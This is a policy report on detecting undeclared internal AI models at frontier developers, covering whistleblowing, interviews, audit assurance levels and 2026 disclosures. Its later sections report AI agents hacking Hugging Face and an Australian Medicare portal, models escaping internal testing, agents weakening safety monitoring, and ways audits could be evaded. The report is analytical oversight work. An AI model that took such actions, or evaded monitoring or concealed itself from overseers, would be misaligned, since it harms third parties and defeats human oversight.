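| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Industry regulators, such as those for energy or medicine | 13% |
| Journalists | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator | 7% |
| Others, including financial analysts, shareholders and lawyers | 25% |

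Employees exposed the most frauds of any single group, about 26, but industry regulators exposed 20 and auditors 16, and gaps that small could be due to chance. Industry regulators and the SEC together exposed 20% of the frauds, more than employees did. When Dyck and colleagues gave more weight to frauds with larger fines and settlements, journalists led with 24%.

Employees may have contributed more than these figures suggest. Dyck and colleagues credited a journalist only if the story cited no source, not even an anonymous one, but they acknowledge that an employee could have secretly tipped off whoever got the credit.

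Employees' tips are therefore one of the main ways frauds are detected, but they expose well under half of the detected cases. When the company itself is the suspect, they expose only slightly more than regulators or auditors do. Neither study can show what share of all frauds tips expose, because both cover only detected frauds.

The shares can also change when the rules change. After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, new standards gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, and the share of cases they exposed rose from 6% to 24%. Illinois's AI auditors might similarly find more undeclared models if the law required them to search for such models.

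### What makes people report

An employee can report only what they know. Dyck and colleagues estimate that having inside information makes a potential whistleblower 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud, although the effect disappears when larger frauds are given more weight.

An engineer who uses a model every day may not know whether the company has declared it. California keeps developers' risk summaries confidential, so staff can't check them. A regulator could require each developer to show its declaration to its own technical staff, who could then spot a missing model. Companies that keep projects secret from most of their employees would object, but they could show each team only the entries for the models it uses. The team could still notice if one of those models had no entry.

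People also need a safe way to report. In the ACFE survey, frauds lasted a median of 11 months at organisations with a hotline or similar channel and 17 months at those without one. Organisations with hotlines probably have better controls in general, so the channel may not explain the whole difference. Whistleblowers who didn't use a formal channel most often went first to their direct supervisor (32%). That would be a poor choice if the supervisor were running an undisclosed project.

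The best evidence that rewards work comes from American health care. Under the False Claims Act, a person who reveals that a company has defrauded the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money recovered. These rewards are more often available in health care because the government pays many of the bills. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. The gap remained after they adjusted for some of the many other differences between health care and other industries. The successful whistleblowers in their sample who sued under this law received $46.7 million on average.

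Most whistleblowers can expect much less money and a good deal of trouble at work. Of the employees Dyck and colleagues could name, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their jobs change significantly. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the employee did not come forward by name. These figures probably understate the danger, because people who expected the worst treatment likely stayed silent.

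Legal protection alone may do little to change this. Congress strengthened protection for corporate whistleblowers in 2002, but Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that this led employees to expose more frauds. Their data ends in 2004, so it covers only the law's first two years.

### The SEC's awards

The SEC runs the best-known reward programme. Whistleblowers can receive 10% to 30% of the penalties collected if their information leads to a successful case with penalties above $1 million, according to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* recommends the programme as a model for AI and reports that it has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

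| Fiscal year | Awards | People or awards |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | More than $255 million | 47 |
| 2025 | More than $60 million | 48 |
| 2026 | More than $158 million | 65 |

The 2024 figures come from the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), and the 2026 figures come from Smoak's *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026* (2026).

Whistleblowers can't count on being paid. In 2025 the SEC received about 27,000 tips and issued final denials to 275 people who had claimed awards. One whistleblower who had helped with a successful case received nothing because the SEC had not yet collected any money. Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026* reports that the agency denied all 24 claims it decided in the first quarter of fiscal 2026.

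The SEC's figures show that tips regularly help it win cases, but they don't show how many tipsters would have come forward without a reward. The health-care comparison is better evidence on that question.

People who took part in the wrongdoing can still receive an award under the programme, though usually a smaller one. The SEC reduced four awards for this reason in 2025. The same rule would be useful at AI companies, because the people who know most about a secret model are those who built it, and many would stay silent if admitting their part ruled out a reward.

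However, a programme that paid employees a share of the penalty would give them little incentive to report violations of the American state AI laws. California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so even a 30% share would be only $300,000. Employees at leading developers can hold shares worth millions. If an employee stood to lose $5 million in shares and expected 20% of the penalty, the penalty would have to be $25 million for the employee to break even, or $100 million if the employee had only a one-in-four chance of being paid. Legislators could avoid this problem by paying fixed awards from public funds.

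The existing SEC programme might cover some cases. If a developer misled investors about the models it had, an employee could report that as securities fraud, even if the company's shares weren't publicly traded.

### Whistleblowing at AI companies

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had never taken back anyone's shares and that he was embarrassed by the clause. OpenAI then released most former staff from the agreements.

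The next month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked companies to drop such agreements and set up anonymous ways to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because these laws mostly cover reports of illegal conduct, and many AI risks were not yet regulated.

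California's SB 53 addresses part of this complaint. Since January 2026, it has barred frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" who reports a concern to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company. Contracts can't forbid these reports either. These protections apply if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the Act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports and give the person who reported a concern monthly updates.

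A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That would include a safety researcher but probably not the engineer who schedules training jobs or the accountant who pays for them, though either of those two might notice an undeclared project. An older California law protects employees in any job who report a suspected violation of the law to a government agency. Contractors generally fall outside both laws, but New York's general whistleblower law also covers former employees and independent contractors.

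The European Commission's AI Office opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People can send evidence in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions, all anonymously. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act, including contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. But the protection works through the laws of EU member states, so it may not help an engineer employed and fired in San Francisco.

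The United States still has no federal law specific to AI whistleblowers. Republican senator Chuck Grassley introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) with sponsors from both parties. It would protect people who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law and failures to respond to serious dangers from AI. Legisletter's *S. 1792* explains that they could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. An employee who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive double their lost pay. The bill had not left its first committee by June 2026, although the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups had urged the committee's chairman to support it.

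No public case from 2025 or 2026 appears to involve an employee telling a regulator about an undeclared model. The nearest examples concern other dangers. In November 2025, Robert Gruendel, the former head of product safety at the robot maker Figure AI, sued the company, alleging that it fired him for warning that its robots could fracture a human skull. Figure said it fired him for poor performance. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI described their worries about unreleased models to Axios in November 2026, but SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to journalists.

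Whistleblowers may have made reports even though no cases are public. California keeps their reports confidential, and the Attorney General's first annual summary of them isn't due until 2027.

### Reporting a model that is lawful but undeclared

Suppose an engineer in California knows about an internal model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below the American threshold. Hundreds of colleagues use it, and the company hasn't told any regulator. If the company had no duty to declare the model, the engineer wouldn't be reporting a violation by revealing that it exists, so SB 53 would protect them only if they reasonably believed that the model posed a catastrophic danger.

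The law protects an engineer who has reasonable grounds to think that the training run exceeded 10^26 FLOP, or that the company skipped an assessment its own safety framework required, even if the engineer turns out to be wrong. Someone who understands the thresholds and knows that the company has complied is in a weaker legal position.

Trade-secret law has a similar gap. A 2016 federal law lets people disclose trade secrets confidentially to officials or a lawyer, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. An employee who reveals a lawful model could be fired and sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement.

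The EU's rules are somewhat more generous. The engineer's model is well above the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP, so failing to notify the Commission could be a breach if the AI Act applies to the model. Under the directive, a breach also includes conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules, even if it isn't strictly unlawful. An engineer in Paris could argue that this covers keeping a powerful model just outside a legal definition, though courts haven't settled the question for AI.

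The federal bill wouldn't close the gap because it covers violations of federal law, and leaving a model out of a state risk summary doesn't violate federal law.

Requiring the company-wide list of models discussed earlier would protect employees who report an undisclosed model, because any omission would be a violation and existing whistleblower laws would cover reporting it. Alternatively, legislators could protect any truthful, confidential statement to a regulator about which models a developer has. Companies would reasonably worry about leaks, but a regulator can keep a model's name secret, and an employee wouldn't need to hand over weights or code to report that the model exists.

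### How interviews work

Interviews let an overseer reach people who would never come forward. Baker and colleagues expect interviews to reveal violations mainly through inconsistencies between people's answers. An overseer would choose which employees to interview, ask each one the same factual questions without a manager present, and compare their answers with one another and with the company's records.

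The choice of employees to interview strongly affects the chance of reaching someone who knows about an undeclared model. Suppose 60 of a company's 4,000 employees know about one. Interviewing ten random employees would give about a 14% chance of reaching at least one of the 60. If 40 of them belong to a group of 200 research engineers and cluster operators, interviewing ten random members of that group would raise the chance to about 90%. The overseer should therefore draw most names from the teams most likely to know, and should not let the company choose who attends.

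Selecting interviewees at random also protects whistleblowers. If an overseer interviews 30 people every six months and then finds a hidden model, managers can't easily tell whether the overseer learned of it from an interview, a separate tip, or the records.

Asking staff about their own work is more useful than asking whether the company has complied. An engineer may not know whether the company has declared every model and project, but can say which models they used last week, which was the most capable, who gave them access and which projects they may not discuss with outsiders. If seven engineers describe a model that their team leader says they have never heard of, the overseer can question the team leader again. Honest employees forget things and use different names for the same model, so a single mismatch shouldn't count as evidence of lying.

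Private interviews with employees are hard to arrange. American workplace-safety inspectors have a legal right to question employees privately, and inspectors of AI developers could be given a similar right. Employees should be able to bring their own lawyer, but a company lawyer in the room would hear every answer on the company's behalf.

UN weapons inspectors in Iraq had a similar problem. In November 2002 the Security Council gave them the right to interview anyone they chose without Iraqi officials present. By 7 March 2003 they had requested private interviews with 38 people, and only ten had accepted on the inspectors' terms, seven of them in the previous week. A right to interview people privately is of little use if they expect to be punished for agreeing.

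Interviews in Iraq were more productive when inspectors already had documents. In 1995, records from foreign suppliers showed that Iraq had bought tens of tonnes of material for growing bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraqi officials could not explain the purchases, and that July they admitted producing biological agents. They denied having put the agents into weapons until August, when Hussein Kamel, a son-in-law of Saddam Hussein who had run the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. An AI overseer could similarly start with an unexplained gap in a developer's records of chip use and ask several engineers separately what ran on those chips.

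Interviewers can also be wrong to disbelieve a denial. In 2003 many Iraqi scientists said that the country no longer had banned weapons, and American investigators later found no stockpiles. If an overseer treats every denial as a lie, interviews can only increase suspicion. Before the interviews start, the overseer should decide what pattern of answers and records would count as evidence that nothing is missing.

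American auditing standards require financial auditors to ask managers, internal auditors and other employees about fraud. Under those standards, answers alone aren't sufficient evidence, so auditors also look for documents that support them.

Penalties for lying give employees a reason to tell the truth. Knowingly lying to a US federal official about a matter within their agency's authority is punishable by up to five years in prison. That law wouldn't normally apply to an interview with a private evaluator, who would have to rely on their contract with the developer. Employees can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them, and an overseer can't fairly treat a refusal as a confession.

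Lie detectors are a poor substitute for corroboration. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that the CIA and NSA require their staff to take polygraph tests, although scientists haven't established that the tests are reliable for screening. The paper suggests that even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. But if a test wrongly flagged 10% of honest people, screening 200 honest engineers would put about 20 of them under suspicion. Baker and colleagues also warn that better lie-detection technology could be abused.

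A less intrusive option is to have several people sign the declaration. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* proposes regular statements from at least five employees in different divisions, each stating that no banned research is under way. A domestic regulator could include the heads of research, computing, security and finance among the signatories, with each confirming the part of the model list they can check. This would help with honest ignorance of the kind found at Cruise, and a manager who wanted to hide a project would have to deceive or recruit all the signatories.

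### Small teams and loyal staff

The most serious limit is that a small team may contain nobody willing to talk. Baker and colleagues say that the effectiveness of whistleblower schemes depends on the number and loyalty of the people involved. If 60 people know about a model and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it, there is about a 70% chance that at least one will. With six people, the chance falls to 11%. Security clearances make this worse, because managers can choose whom to admit and employees may face prosecution for telling the wrong person.

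Better rewards and protection can recover some of the loss. If they raised each person's chance of reporting to 10%, a six-person team would have about a 47% chance of producing a tip. To get back to 70%, each person would need an 18% chance of reporting. An overseer can also turn to people outside the team. Someone has to approve the project's budget and keep its computers running, and those people may notice the project without knowing its purpose.

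The people who could advance frontier AI are also few enough to track to some extent. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests there are roughly tens of thousands worldwide. If a leading researcher has stopped publishing and no declared project lists them, an overseer could ask what they do now. Such a change has many ordinary explanations, so it would justify little more than a question.

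Loyalty can keep even a large team quiet. Employees may believe in the company's mission, fear helping a competitor, or think that the model is safer in their hands than in anyone else's. But loyalty to a mission can also lead people to report, as it seems to have done for some who signed the 2024 letter. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth as a result.

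Leaders can make reporting seem less disloyal. In 1973 the CIA's director, James Schlesinger, ordered all employees to report any activities outside the agency's legal charter. The replies filled nearly 700 pages and included accounts of illegal surveillance and break-ins. An AI company's chief executive could give staff a similar instruction about undeclared models. It would work best against projects hidden from the chief executive, and employees would have little reason to trust it if the chief executive were behind the secrecy.

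Employees who own shares in the company have another reason to stay quiet, since a scandal could lower the share price even if nobody retaliates. A law could offer whistleblowers larger awards and forbid companies from cancelling shares or blocking their sale because someone made a protected report, though the shares could still lose value.

### False and mistaken tips

An open reporting channel also attracts useless tips. Two people sent about 12,000 of the SEC's roughly 27,000 tips in 2025. The agency can permanently bar people who repeatedly make frivolous claims for awards, and it barred five that year. An AI regulator would receive far fewer tips, but it might have only a handful of staff to read them.

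A convincing false tip can do serious damage. An Iraqi defector code-named Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological-weapons laboratories. The United States presented his account to the UN in February 2003 as part of its case for war, although American intelligence officers had hardly any direct contact with him. Investigators never found the laboratories, and in 2011 he admitted making them up.

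Overseers can guard against false tips by asking for details they can check. A tip that includes a model's internal name, the date staff began using it and the location of its weights can be tested against storage and access records within hours, whereas a claim that "the company has a secret superintelligence" gives overseers almost nothing to investigate. They should make the same checks even when a source seems credible, and should avoid naming the source. Many tips will be sincere but mistaken, perhaps because an employee has heard of a declared model under an unfamiliar code name.

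### When AI agents replace the staff

Companies increasingly use AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to write code and run experiments. If agents let six people do work that once took 60, the number of potential whistleblowers falls by 90%. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* expects AI systems to do a substantial share, and perhaps all, of AI research by the time any international agreement takes effect. It also notes that AI systems are easy to copy and much harder to detect than human researchers.

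An overseer could make up for some of the missing witnesses by examining the agents' records. An agent's instructions, messages and commands can form a detailed account of a project, and searching them raises fewer privacy objections than reading employees' email. The overseer would need the power to demand these records and a way to detect deletions, such as the tamper-evident logs described earlier. Even then, a few people could avoid this scrutiny by running the agents on separate machines and keeping no logs.

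An overseer might even ask a developer's AI agents which models they had trained or worked with. In tests that Anthropic described in May 2025, its Claude Opus 4 model sometimes tried to email regulators or journalists about apparent fraud when instructed to act boldly. But a developer can train or instruct its agents to conceal a project, and an agent may give a false answer by mistake, so the agents' answers would be useful mainly as leads to check against other records.

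A law could also preserve some human witnesses by requiring several named employees from different departments to approve every large training run and every new internal deployment, no matter how much of the work AI agents do. Each of these employees would know about the model, have legal protection for reporting it, and face a penalty for signing a false record. A company could still skip the approvals, but running a large job without them would itself be a violation, and the engineers who keep the chips running might notice the job.

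## What outsiders have learned about unreleased models at AI companies

In 2026, outsiders learned about unreleased models through evaluation agreements, a leak, a hacking incident, anonymous sources and the companies' own announcements. No outsider appears to have found one by searching a company's records or computers.

### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is the broadest outside look at internal models so far. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR, a nonprofit evaluator, assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. Even an honest company would leave such a deployment out of its declaration, because it wouldn't know the deployment existed.

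Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the reasoning the models write out while working. It also gave METR non-public information about what those models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was making progress. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its non-public information METR could publish. A METR researcher also spent weeks working inside Anthropic with access to its internal systems, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026).

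This approach suits undisclosed models better than the usual test before a release because it covers models that a company may never sell, which the usual test misses. For example, METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a published evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, dated 26 June 2026. It lists none for the more capable research prototype that OpenAI was also running by 9 July.

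METR relied on the companies to identify their best models. Its executive summary says that each company provided its most capable internal models, but does not describe any search of storage, access lists or job records that might have revealed a better one.

METR could still have noticed a crude substitution. If a company reported rapid progress but supplied a model no better than one it had been selling for months, METR would have had reason to ask why. Later releases allow another check. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February, eight days into the assessment, so METR can compare that date with when it received each model. This check doesn't work for a model the company never releases or mentions.

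People could also honestly disagree about which model is "most capable", since one may be best at mathematics and another at hacking. Like the proposed disclosure rule based on a company's best model, the request could miss an older model without safeguards.

The terms of the pilot limited what readers could learn, because any company could leave silently before approving the use of its non-public information. If a company had realised halfway through that METR's questions were leading towards a secret project, it could have withdrawn, and the public report would have covered three companies with no sign that a fourth had taken part.

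Companies could also redact or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR told readers about a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, a judgement it admits was subjective. However, the companies had no right to approve the final industry-wide report. Under some earlier agreements, METR had needed a company's approval before publishing.

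METR acknowledges these limits, writing that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". It needs good relations with the companies, which affected both the right to leave and how hard it contested redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR takes no payment for this work, so it doesn't have the financial motive that Gujarat's pollution auditors had, but a company can still refuse to let it back in.

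### METR's later work at Anthropic

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, and it now lists a second one that ran from August to October. In November it published a detailed study of one company, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic could again redact non-public information, but this time METR had the right to disclose that material had been redacted and whether the findings depended on it.

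METR used that right to report that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Readers still can't check much of the reasoning, but they know roughly where the gaps are, which is an improvement on the spring report.

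In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), based partly on a private version of Anthropic's August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low. But it thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it assessed.

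The public can learn about a model weeks after an evaluator does. METR (2026) recorded its observations of an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, and Anthropic announced the model on 9 November. METR's longer study, published four days before the announcement, called the same snapshot "Model 3 Early". An overseer comparing the two documents before METR explained the connection could have mistaken one model for two. Giving each set of weights a permanent identifier, such as its hash, would prevent this.

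Anthropic has also widened METR's access. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". This resembles the staff account suggested earlier for resident inspectors, and is similarly weak at revealing projects confined to a few people.

How much this access helps find hidden models depends on whether it includes storage records, lists of who can use which model, and the company's computing accounts. Anthropic says it can't publish some facts, including computing and training information, and is giving evaluators deep access to its information instead. If that includes complete computing records, METR could try the kind of compute accounting described earlier.

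### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines four "AI Assurance Levels" for judging how much confidence an audit of an AI company deserves. At higher levels, auditors spend more time, have access to more information and accept less without verification.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | Main access | What it can detect | What it can miss |
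|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Several versions of one system; the company's written statements | Obvious safety failures in that system | Undisclosed systems and training runs; any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | At least several months; $1 million or more | Closer access to key systems; records of how the company divides its computing power; staff interviews | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Undisclosed training runs and systems; long-running concealment |
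| 3: high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models; detailed computing accounts; authority to examine anything | Undisclosed major training runs; most concealment | Deception that compromises the monitoring or involves several parties; tampered chips |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records; several independent audit teams; short-notice inspections | Small hidden training runs; secret versions without safeguards | Completely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in established cryptography |

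Only level 4 is meant to withstand a determined attempt to deceive the auditors. At level 1, auditors mostly trust the company's statements. At level 2, they gather their own evidence but assume that the areas they sample are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving them. A company hiding a project would keep it out of the areas they sample.

Auditors at level 3 can look anywhere, which makes concealment much harder. But they still assume that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent, so a company that had corrupted the monitoring could mislead them. Brundage and colleagues accept that a very sceptical party would not rely on such an audit when the stakes were very high.

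At level 4, the auditors test those assumptions too. Specialists try to fool the monitoring system, and auditors take apart a sample of chips to look for tampering. The audit teams share no dependencies, so a mistake by one is less likely to mislead the others. Employees can earn rewards for reporting computing power that the company hasn't accounted for.

The size of a hidden project also affects whether an audit would reveal it. In Brundage and colleagues' example of level 3, the auditors conclude that there are no undisclosed training runs above an agreed threshold. If the threshold were 10^26 FLOP, a company could fine-tune a secret variant with a hundredth of that amount and the auditors' conclusion would still be true. Level 4 is meant to catch small runs and small-scale use of a hidden model.

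Nobody appears to have carried out a level 4 audit. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues called it infeasible with current technology and suggested that it might be ready in late 2027 if major investment began soon. They thought level 3 might be possible in early 2027. METR's four-company pilot seems to fall between levels 1 and 2. It examined companies as well as individual models, but it covered only a month, and the companies chose the models.

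Brundage and colleagues recommend level 2 audits as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They say these audits can't detect undisclosed training runs, so the industry could meet the goal without solving this problem. The recommendation is still a sensible first step, because level 2 auditors would see some computing records and interview staff, and might find a model that a company had forgotten to list.

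### Models that became known in other ways

The table shows how outsiders learned of several models in 2026. It includes the Medicare case because of how the news reached the government, although an agent's involvement doesn't by itself mean the underlying model was unreleased.

| Model | Who learned of it, and when | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview | Journalists and the public, late March | Draft announcement that Anthropic had left publicly accessible by mistake |
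| OpenAI model for long-running tasks | The public, 20 July | OpenAI's account of misbehaviour during internal use |
| OpenAI research prototype | Hugging Face and the public, by 21 July | Hugging Face detected an attack, and OpenAI identified its models |
| Model behind an OpenAI agent | Australia's government, September | Notice of a breach that had happened in June |
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR by 23 September; the public on 9 November | Evaluation agreement, then Anthropic's announcement |
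| Anthropic research version of Claude | The public, November | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics |
| More powerful models at Anthropic and OpenAI | Axios and its readers, 24 November | More than two dozen sources |

Fortune reported on a leaked draft announcement of Anthropic's Mythos Preview that described a new tier of models larger and more capable than Opus, and Anthropic confirmed that it was testing the model. The leak came about a month after Anthropic's staff had begun using the model and less than two weeks before the company announced it. The draft existed because Anthropic was already preparing to publicise the model, so this kind of leak would not reveal a model that a company never intends to release.

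On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems that week. The company reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Even with that evidence, it didn't know which model was responsible until OpenAI identified one of its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

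Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dates the attack to 9–13 July. Citing Reuters, Forlini writes that OpenAI employees began to see signs of their models' involvement on the weekend of 18–19 July, after Hugging Face's disclosure. OpenAI says its own security team discovered the unusual activity, and at the end of July it was still unclear exactly when the company realised what had happened. If the Reuters dates are right, an OpenAI executive who was asked on 15 July what the company's models had been doing could have answered sincerely and still left out the attack.

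OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later, it said the second model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. By then, OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the prototype and restricted researchers' access. The difference matters to an overseer because a testing scheme for upcoming releases might cover a "pre-release" model but would probably miss a prototype meant only for research.

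OpenAI faced public pressure in the week between those statements. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes former OpenAI board member Helen Toner asking for more information about the attack and about how companies use their own AI internally. The pressure may have sped up the clarification, although OpenAI had already promised to share more. Its account remained incomplete. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Forlini that the company had named two of the models but that the attack involved "a combination of different models", which may mean that others took part.

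The Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that models from Anthropic as well as OpenAI escaped internal testing and hacked other companies.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government heard about it only in September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The government apparently hadn't detected the breach of its own system, so for about three months it had no reason to ask OpenAI which model was involved.

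In November, more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these could be released safely (Mills, 2026, *AI employees sound alarm*). OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that it might slow down or hold back. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputed that the models exist.

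The number of sources makes the article credible, but a regulator would need more detail to act on it. The article doesn't give the models' names, how many there are, or when staff began using them, so a regulator couldn't tell whether they were already in a confidential risk summary. It would still give the regulator good reason to ask each company for a list of its internal models and the date each came into use.

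The Riemann proof reached the public more directly. Mills reports that the Anthropic mathematician who presented it had used an unreleased research version of Claude. Mathematicians can check the proof without access to the model, so they have strong evidence of what someone achieved with the model. But they know which model was involved because Anthropic disclosed it. If the company had published only the proof, they could have suspected an unreleased model but not identified it.

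### Weighing the companies' own disclosures

OpenAI has volunteered some embarrassing information. On 20 July, the day before OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described problems with a model that a limited number of staff were using for long tasks. The model misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's earlier tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access, developed new tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access.

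By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Four days later, OpenAI described two more, in which agents had weakened its safety monitoring. A company gains little in the short term from such admissions, so they are more believable than a claim that its models behave well. They also help other developers look for the same problems.

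The disclosures are weaker evidence of how much remains undisclosed. Nineteen cases could be nearly all of the serious ones or a small fraction, and OpenAI decides what to publish and when. Readers of the July account learned about the long-running model only after OpenAI had paused it, changed its safeguards and restored some access, so they could not object before staff started using it again.

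An overseer could estimate a company's openness from the incidents that outsiders discover independently. If outsiders found ten incidents and the company had already reported seven, that would suggest it reports roughly 70% of the incidents outsiders can detect. For OpenAI, the clearest independent discovery in 2026 is the Hugging Face attack, which Hugging Face disclosed first, but one case is far too few for an estimate. The method would also provide little information about incidents that never leave the company's own computers.

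Publishing more of the evidence would help outsiders judge both the companies and their evaluators. Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, argues that companies' current safety claims are too vague to verify. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wants evaluators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible, so that readers don't have to rely on the evaluators' judgement. Cotra accepts that readers would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, and that some evidence will have to be redacted to protect companies' trade secrets.

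Unlike vaguer claims, a developer's statement that it has listed every model its staff can use could be disproved by a single counterexample. Evaluators could test that claim now, before researchers agree on how to measure the risk of losing control of AI.

Incident reports could help check such a list but can't replace it, because a hidden model that behaves well produces no incident. The state laws define incidents so narrowly that many reports are voluntary, and companies don't have to include details that would identify a model. If OpenAI's account of the July attack had given the prototype's permanent identifier and the date staff first used it, California could have checked whether the prototype appeared in the company's risk summary for that quarter.
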